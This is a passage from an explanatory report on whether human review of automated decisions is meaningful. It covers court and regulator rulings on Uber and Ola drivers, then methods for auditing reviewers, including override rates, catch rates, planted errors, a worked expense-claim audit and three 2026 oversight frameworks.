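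The size of the fine does not help to estimate it, because the authority based the fine on Uber's turnover. Rijo puts worldwide turnover in 2025 at about €44.5 billion, which makes the fine about 1.85% of that and a little under half the legal maximum. A smaller company that treated the same number of drivers in the same way would have faced a much smaller fine.

Both sides agree that the practices have ended. *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) quotes Uber describing them as "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", and according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, Uber has stopped the violations. The case is therefore evidence about Uber's past conduct, not about how it treats drivers now. Uber has appealed, and no court has made a final decision yet. Sterling notes that European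 fines on large technology companies often shrink or disappear after years of appeals.

The Dutch authority found that there had been no review, so it did not have to decide how good a review must be. Courts in Amsterdam had already faced the harder question of what to do when Uber said its staff had reviewed the decision.

### What the Amsterdam courts accepted as proof

Four drivers sued Uber after it permanently deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that software had only raised the suspicion, and that a specialised team had then investigated using internal protocols and its own experience. The company said two team members had to agree before it closed an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation and found that there had been meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision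 making Uber*.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. It found that the staff's part was not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted from the judgment by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers). Uber described its procedure much as it had before, but the appeal court wanted evidence that staff had followed it in these drivers' cases.

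| What Uber said | What the appeal court found missing |
|---|---|
| A specialised team investigated | The qualifications and knowledge of the staff involved |
| Staff looked at facts beyond the software's signal | An explanation of how their work had influenced the decision |
| Staff could confirm fraud or rule it out | Examples or numbers of drivers whom staff had spoken to before deciding whether a temporary block should become permanent |

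*Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a press release by Worker Info Exchange, which brought the cases, includes extracts from the ruling that show the first gap. *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes the second, and WageIndicator's *April 2023* describes the third. Uber's rule that two employees must agree did not fill any of these gaps. Two people who both accept the software's signal will always agree, so their agreement doesn't show whether either of them investigated.

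The fourth driver lost. According to BDK Advokati, Uber said it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed that. The court found that this made real human intervention plausible enough. Uber had also told this driver what behaviour led to the deactivation, while its messages to the other three gave no specific details.

An interview is useful evidence because it leaves a record and gives the driver a chance to explain the detour. But it does not prove that the reviewer had an open mind, since a company could interview every suspected driver and never clear one. An employee who spends an hour comparing a driver's route with traffic records might review the case better than one who holds a five-minute interview, but the company could still lose in court if it kept no record of the comparison.

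The ruling therefore establishes less than the Dutch authority's later decision does. It shows that Uber failed to prove that its staff had a real influence on three decisions, but it doesn't show that nobody in the team ever looked at the evidence. Placing the burden of proof on the company is reasonable, since a driver in London cannot find out what happened at Uber's office in Kraków. But a company with careful reviewers and poor records then looks the same to a court as one whose reviewers approve decisions without checking them.

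The two proceedings also conflict less than the headlines suggest. The Dutch authority's finding on suspected fraud concerned temporary suspensions, and Uber's defence was that people reviewed the permanent ones. The appeal court examined permanent deactivations for fraud, and Uber could not support that defence with evidence in three of the four cases. Four drivers who chose to sue are too few to show how the review team handled other cases.

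### Human review and the right to an explanation

The three successful drivers were also entitled to know which factors the system had considered and roughly how much weight each carried, but the fourth was not. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the rulings, explains that the court limited this right to solely automated decisions. Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020 and granted such a request even though the decision was not fully automated.

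Metikoš prefers the Austrian reading, because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes. Under the Dutch court's reading, a company that adds just enough human review to pass the test also escapes the duty to explain its algorithm. A driver would need that explanation as much as anyone else if software wrongly flagged them for fraud and a person then dismissed them after a genuine but mistaken review. The Platform Work Directive reduces this problem for people who work through an app by requiring explanations of decisions that a system only supports.

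Uber argued that explaining its fraud detection would reveal trade secrets and help people evade it. The court accepted that a company may protect such secrets but did not accept that this justified withholding everything. A company can tell a driver that the system relied mainly on three long detours without publishing the threshold at which a detour counts as suspicious.

In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not given two of the drivers the information that the appeal court had ordered. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU, Uber had supplied more details of the human review but nothing meaningful about the profiling. The court rejected Uber's renewed argument that the decisions were not automated. Penalties of €4,000 a day had by then reached €584,000. Uber can easily afford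 that, and the judge raised the possibility that it was deliberately withholding information to protect its business model.

### Decisions that seem too small to review

Three drivers brought a related case against Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that operated in Britain. They wanted to know about Ola's fraud probability scores, its earnings profiles of drivers, and how it allocated rides. The argument was largely about whether these decisions affected drivers enough for the restriction on automated decisions to apply. If they didn't, it wouldn't matter whether a person had reviewed them.

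Ola mostly won on this point at first instance in 2021. EU Law Analysis (2021) reports that the court found the drivers had not shown a sufficiently serious effect from the earnings profiles, the detection of irregularities or the allocation of rides. The court treated Ola's automated penalties and deductions differently. That distinction is intuitive, because a deduction takes a definite sum from a driver, who cannot say what a ride they were never offered would have been worth.

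In April 2023 the Court of Appeal ordered Ola to disclose how it used the earnings profiles and fraud scores to allocate work and fares. According to Worker Info Exchange, neither Uber nor Ola convinced the court that people were meaningfully involved in decisions about pay and work allocation. Worker Info Exchange was a party to the dispute and has an interest in reading the rulings broadly, but the order against Ola is consistent with its account.

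In a parallel case about Uber's pricing, the same court explained why small decisions can matter. The system sets a price for every ride, and together those prices determine what a driver earns. Almost any pay system would seem harmless if judged one ride at a time. A driver paid 50 cents less per ride than others would hardly notice on a single trip, but at 60 rides a week for 48 weeks, the difference comes to €1,440 a year.

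In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a collective claim now before the Dutch courts, a foundation alleges that Uber's software sets drivers' pay for each ride and decides who is offered it, without human intervention, and that no legal exception permits this. The court has not ruled on these allegations.

If Uber lost this claim, it could not comply by having a person review each decision first, as it could in the deactivation cases. An employee can investigate before Uber closes a driver's account, because a permanent dismissal can wait a few days. But a passenger will not wait while an employee considers which of five nearby drivers should get the ride and for how much, and a reviewer who had to approve thousands of such offers an hour could not properly consider each one. Uber would have to rely on an exception, with a person available to drivers who contest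 the results, or change how the system sets pay and allocates rides.

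## Measuring whether a reviewer's involvement is meaningful

Uber lost three drivers' cases because it could not show that its staff had influenced the decisions. An organisation can collect evidence of staff influence before anyone sues, and an auditor can ask for it.

### Can the reviewer act, and does it help?

Evidence that a reviewer has authority, training, information and time shows only that review is possible. To show that review works, an auditor needs evidence that the reviewer catches errors and changes outcomes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes ways to test for both. The auditor can use a checklist to establish whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. The auditor can also run an experiment, watching overseers at work for a set period and counting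 how often they notice bad outputs and override them correctly.

The checklist should come first because it takes little effort and a failure can be enough to show that the reviewer's involvement isn't meaningful. An auditor can test authority by asking a reviewer to reverse a decision and checking whether the reversal takes effect. If it doesn't, there is little point in measuring how many errors the reviewer notices. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, calls for manageable caseloads, qualified and independent reviewers, and a log of overrides with reasons. It also calls for organisations to plan how they will test samples of outputs against acceptable error rates, but that tests the AI more than the reviewer.

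Passing the checklist proves much less. In the earlier recruitment example, the manager had training, authority and every application on screen, but still rejected 400 applicants after a glance. Langer and colleagues suggest adding an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. The checklist would have clearly but wrongly passed this manager, so their suggestion would not have led to an experiment. It makes more sense to run one wherever a missed error could do serious harm, even when the checklist result is good.

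### Why an override rate means little by itself

The override rate is the easiest measure to collect, because software can log every change a reviewer makes. Each of these three reviewers has changed 40 of 1,000 outputs, an override rate of 4%:

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs from the AI | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs wrongly changed | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
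| B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| C | 100 | 10 | 30 | 120 |

Reviewers with the same override rate can perform very differently. One may make no mistakes, another may miss most errors, and a third may do worse than the AI would have done alone. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, make the same point about low override rates. If reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be good or the reviewers may not really be checking. A high rate doesn't show that review is working either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases alongside the numbers.

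An auditor who also knows the AI's error rate can work out the minimum number of errors a reviewer missed. A reviewer cannot have corrected more outputs than they changed, so B must have missed at least 60 errors. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing at all. This argument holds only if the operator has seen enough cases. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, even a perfect reviewer would probably have changed nothing after seeing 200.

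To estimate the AI's error rate, an auditor must check a random sample of its outputs, including those the reviewer approved. The auditor should also calculate the override rate separately for each kind of recommendation. A hiring manager who changes 4% of ratings may have reconsidered only applicants the software rated highly and accepted every low rating.

### Catch rate and false override rate

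The catch rate and the false override rate are much more informative, and the formula for when review reduces errors depends on both. If the auditor measured only the catch rate, a reviewer who reversed every yes-or-no answer would get a perfect score.

Calculating either rate requires knowing the right answers. The easiest way to learn them is to track errors that are discovered later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether someone found each defect in AI-generated work during review, between review and use, or after the work was in use. If reviewers found 30 defects and another 20 surfaced later, the catch rate appears to be 60%. The true rate is at most 60%, because some defects may not have surfaced yet. This method doesn't work for rejected job applicants, because the employer never sees how they would have performed (the selective labels problem).

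A second expert can instead re-check a sample of cases without seeing what the AI recommended or the reviewer decided. This produces both rates, but it is slower than planting errors when the AI's own errors are rare. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the expert must check 2,500 cases to find about 50 errors.

### Time, first judgements, escalations and unaided work

Time per case can show that careful review was impossible. If reading a file takes four minutes, a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on it has not read it. More time doesn't prove that the review was better, since a reviewer may leave a file open during lunch, and a faster review can be just as good. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display that showed an AI agent's work and the assumptions behind it. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident,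 but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An organisation that measured only time or confidence would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how accurate the reviews were.

An organisation can also have reviewers record a judgement before they see the AI's answer, then look at how often they change their minds. Suppose a reviewer's first judgement differs from the AI's in 40 of 200 cases, and the reviewer switches to the AI's answer in 36 of them. Switching that often can suggest automation bias, but it was usually sensible if the AI was right in 35 of the 40. Agreement from the start is also hard to interpret, because the reviewer and the AI may have made the same mistake from the same evidence. Reviewers who know that the AI's answer is coming may also put little thought into their own.

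Escalations, in which a reviewer passes a case to a more senior colleague, show that reviewers use this option. A low number may mean that the cases were easy or that reviewers fear looking incompetent, while a high number may mean that they are avoiding responsibility. It is more useful to know how often the senior colleague changed the outcome, and whether the change was right. Similarly, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* warns against judging an appeals process by how many people use it, because people may not know that it exists or may fear the consequences. It recommends checking how accessible the process is, how long it takes, how often it leads to a correction, and whether a different person reviews the case.

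Testing reviewers without the AI shows whether they have the skill to do the task, but not whether they use it when an answer is already on the screen. An unaided test is therefore better evidence that review is possible than that it works. It also helps in deciding whether the reviewer would do better working alone.

### Planting errors in real work

The best example of a seeded error test in a real workplace involved radiologists reading breast scans rather than people reviewing AI decisions. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013) added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's screening work over nine months. Each scan went to one of 14 radiologists. The researchers added the scans slowly, so the share of scans with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. No radiologist reported recognising a planted scan.

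The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 scans in a laboratory session, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. Both the setting and the frequency of cancer had changed, so the comparison is imperfect. But it supports the earlier suspicion that laboratory tests overestimate how much reviewers catch in routine work, and it is a good reason to test reviewers in their ordinary jobs, with realistic numbers of errors.

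The planted cases can also change how people work. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter that was present in only 10% of displays. Adding displays that always contained the letter, with feedback after each, helped the students find it in the ordinary displays. Further experiments suggested that the added displays worked by making the target seem more common, and that they mainly helped people find targets that looked like the planted ones. A reviewer may therefore catch more errors during a test than before or after it. If the organisation plants only misread qualifications, reviewers may get better at spotting those but not other errors.

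Extra vigilance can lead to more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in a simulation of breast screening, inserting extra targets led people to find more targets but almost tripled their false alarms. A seeded test should therefore include outputs known to be correct, so that the auditor can see whether reviewers have become better at telling right from wrong or merely more suspicious.

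The catch rate also depends on which errors the auditor plants. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. With more omissions, every system would probably have scored lower. Litvak did not measure false alarms and does not know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. Tests of human reviewers can have the same two weaknesses.

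An auditor can check how realistic planted errors are by adapting a ratio that Ghanem proposes and dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own errors by their miss rate on independently planted ones. If a reviewer misses 60% of the AI's errors but only 40% of the planted ones, the ratio is 1.5. The planted errors were too easy to catch, perhaps because the AI's own mistakes look more plausible. Planting errors that the AI made in the past reduces this problem. Ghanem also recommends keeping the test cases secret, replacing them regularly, and measuring again whenever the model changes.

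When AI agents do long tasks, the auditor must also consider what the reviewer can see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves an agent's overall plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a later action. If an auditor plants such a mistake and the reviewer misses it, the fault lies in where the organisation put the review.

### A worked audit

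Suppose software recommends whether to pay or refuse employees' expense claims. One reviewer handles 600 claims in an eight-hour day, an average of 48 seconds each if they take no breaks, and changes 24 recommendations, or 4%. An independent check of a random sample of claims suggests the software is wrong on 10% of claims.

The auditor first looks at how much time the reviewer spent. If a careful colleague takes three minutes to compare a claim with its receipts, the reviewer could have checked at most 160 claims that thoroughly. The average time per claim, 48 seconds, doesn't show which claims got a thorough check. The reviewer may have spent the same time on every claim, or 20 seconds on most and five minutes on each of the 60 that looked odd.

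The reviewer overrode only 24 of the 600 recommendations, although about 60 were wrong. Even if every override was right, about 36 errors, or 60%, got through. This figure depends on the estimate of the software's error rate. If the auditor found 20 errors in a sample of 200, the true rate could plausibly be between 7% and 15%. The reviewer could have caught at most 57% of the errors if the rate was 7%, and at most 27% if it was 15%.

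The auditor then plants 50 wrong recommendations over several weeks, and the reviewer corrects 20, a catch rate of 40%. The 95% interval is about 28% to 54%, which is roughly the range of true catch rates that fit the result. Planting 200 errors instead would narrow the interval to about 33% to 47% if the catch rate stayed the same.

The auditor can conclude that this review is not a reliable safeguard. If the company set a minimum catch rate of 70% in advance, the review has failed. If it set 50%, the seeded test alone is inconclusive, because 50% lies within the interval. The evidence favours failure once the override record is included, as long as the 10% estimate is about right.

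The auditor cannot conclude that the reviewer is rubber-stamping, because someone who approved everything without looking would have caught none of the planted errors. The review probably also reduces errors. If more than 12 of the 24 changes were right, the reviewer corrected more recommendations than they spoiled. That requires a catch rate above 20%, and the whole interval for the catch rate is above that threshold, although the comparison assumes that real errors are about as easy to spot as planted ones.

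A second expert could settle this by re-checking the 24 changes, which would take just over an hour at three minutes each. If 20 were right and four wrong, the reviewer caught a third of the real errors and left 44 in the day's claims, including the four the reviewer introduced, compared with 60 without review.

These results don't explain why the reviewer misses so much. The obvious possibility is lack of time, but the reviewer may also lack training, or managers may discourage refusals. The company could test whether time matters by allowing three minutes per claim on randomly chosen days and comparing the catch rates. The existing averages also can't show that the reviewer meaningfully considered a particular employee's claim, which is what would matter under British and EU data protection law if the decision were important enough.

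### Three frameworks from 2026

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. At the least demanding level of their framework, a person takes over when the AI fails. At the next level, the person detects and corrects its errors. At the most demanding level, the person and AI achieve complementarity. Gaube and colleagues then ask whether overseers have the relevant information, notice it, interpret it correctly, are able to act, and have a workable way to do so.

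Gaube and colleagues turned this into a template for organisations to fill in, and tried it on four examples, including software that scores recorded job interviews. In that example, poor audio and unfamiliar accents cause transcription errors, which can lower an applicant's score. A hiring manager therefore gets a warning about the quality of each transcript, while technicians look for shifts in the scores of different groups. By filling in the template, the researchers found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. That is useful to discover on paper, but the template sets no minimum catch rate, and the researchers list how to evaluate oversight as an unsolved problem.

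Ghanem is more specific about what to record. The paper gives seven conditions for effective human review, with at least one indicator for each:

| Condition | Indicator |
|---|---|
| The reviewer can do the task unaided | Share of planted faults found without help, tested regularly |
| There is enough time | Typical review time compared with the time available; length of the queue |
| The evidence and the AI's uncertainty are available | Missing information in decision records |
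| The reviewer makes a judgement before seeing the AI's | Share of decisions with an earlier recorded judgement; how often the two disagree |
| The reviewer stays vigilant | Catch rate on planted faults over time; override rate compared with the AI's error rate |
| The reviewer is independent of the team that builds or runs the AI | Reporting lines and conflicts of interest |
| Someone can stop the system in time | Time taken to stop it in drills |

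Most of these indicators show whether review is possible. Only the vigilance indicators come close to measuring whether it works. The table also has no false override rate, so reviewer C from the earlier example could look acceptable. Ghanem reports no new experiment. One of the paper's untested predictions, which is important for busy organisations, is that when there are many outputs, letting the AI act within fixed limits and checking a sample afterwards should catch more errors than requiring approval for each one.

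READY, a framework from the company Scale AI, treats the success of review as one of the numbers that decide whether an organisation should use an AI agent. As Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *READY or Not*, the overall reliability of a system in which a person reviews some finished outputs is:

(share accepted without review × share of those that are right) + (share reviewed × share of those that end up right)

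Suppose an organisation accepts 70% of outputs without review and 80% of those are right. If 90% of the reviewed outputs end up right, overall reliability is 83%. To reach a target of 76%, the organisation needs only about 67% of reviewed outputs to end up right. Chatrath and colleagues call this the break-even value, and an auditor can compare it with the share that actually end up right. Their framework also requires evidence from cases that weren't used to choose which outputs to review, and the lower end of the confidence interval must meet the target.

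The researchers applied READY to 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patients' records. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet the 76% target, a clinician would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

But no clinician reviewed those answers. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right. One system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could meet the target only by sending every case to a person, so its result came entirely from that assumption. And 90% may be optimistic. If 40% of the answers sent for review were wrong, a reviewer who caught 40% of the errors, like the one in the expenses example, would leave only 76% of the reviewed cases right, even if they never made a right answer wrong. Reaching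 90% would require catching 75% of the errors.

Assumptions about how many errors reviewers correct can affect policy. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates using AI to flag payment errors in a US food assistance programme. If reviewers correct 60% of the real errors that the AI flags, 17 jurisdictions reach the target error rate by reviewing only flagged cases. If reviewers correct all of them, 21 jurisdictions do.

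The three frameworks suit different stages of an audit. An organisation can use the template by Gaube and colleagues to decide who should be looking for what, Ghanem's table to decide which records to keep, and READY to decide how good the reviewers need to be. None has yet been tested with real reviewers in a workplace. This is typical of the field, since *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language model applications, finds that independent evaluations of oversight mechanisms have mostly used simulated conditions. The best workplace evidence comes from older methods, such as the planted breast scans, and from accidents, such as the faulty risk scores in Allegheny County.

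### Objections to measuring review

If an organisation judges reviewers by how often they override the AI, reviewers may change right answers to meet a target. Suppose the expenses reviewer must change 10% of recommendations instead of 4%, and meets the target by changing 36 more at random. Even if all the original changes were right, the extra ones would correct about two errors and make about 34 right answers wrong. That would leave around 68 errors for the day, more than if nobody had reviewed anything. The organisation can avoid this by setting no target for overrides and scoring reviewers on both planted errors and planted right answers, so that random changes don't improve their scores.

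Planted errors could also harm people, so a false accusation of fraud is not an acceptable test case if it might reach a real employee. The breast screening study shows how to prevent this. The planted scans had fictitious names and dates of birth, the hospital blocked them from official reports, and any radiologist who tried to enter a final abnormal report learned that the case was a test. An employer can similarly invent claimants and have the software stop their cases before payment. If an agent can change live records, the safe way to run the test is on a copy of the database.

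The risk to trust, which worried Bainbridge, is harder to remove. Planting errors need not make the AI less reliable, but the AI will look less reliable to anyone who can't tell which errors were planted. It helps to tell reviewers beforehand that tests take place and to reveal each planted case afterwards. The radiologists had agreed to take part, and people in other jobs accept such tests as routine. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a precedent in medical testing, where laboratories must test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples. Many countries also require airports to project images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that some of these images look unrealistic, which could make the test less useful.

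For some decisions nobody knows the correct answer. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that cannot all hold at once, so no single score can show that a reviewer has prevented unfairness. An auditor can still test whether the reviewer's judgement is independent. For example, the auditor can give several recruiters the same invented applications, with software ratings randomly set high for some recruiters and low for others. If recruiters interview 80% of the applicants when the rating is high and 10% of the same applicants when it is low, the rating largely determines who gets an interview. The test measures how much the recruiters' involvement changes the outcome, though it doesn't show whom they should have interviewed.

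Measuring reviewers is itself surveillance of workers. Becker and colleagues describe an airport screening system in which screeners whose monthly scores fall below a set standard must attend remedial training. An office that timed every case and scored every override could control reviewers in the same way that they are supposed to stop software from controlling others. Measurement could also make them worse at the job if they avoid difficult cases to protect their scores.

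An auditor who wants to know whether a review step works usually doesn't need individual scores. Evans and colleagues could not control which radiologist saw which scan, so they treated all 14 radiologists as a single reader. Individual results are also often too imprecise to be fair. For a reviewer who catches three of seven planted errors, the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 75%. An employer can agree with workers' representatives to report only group results and not to use them for discipline. The results can also protect reviewers, because if everyone in the team misses most of the planted errors at 48 seconds per case, the company will find it harder to blame one of them when a real error gets through.
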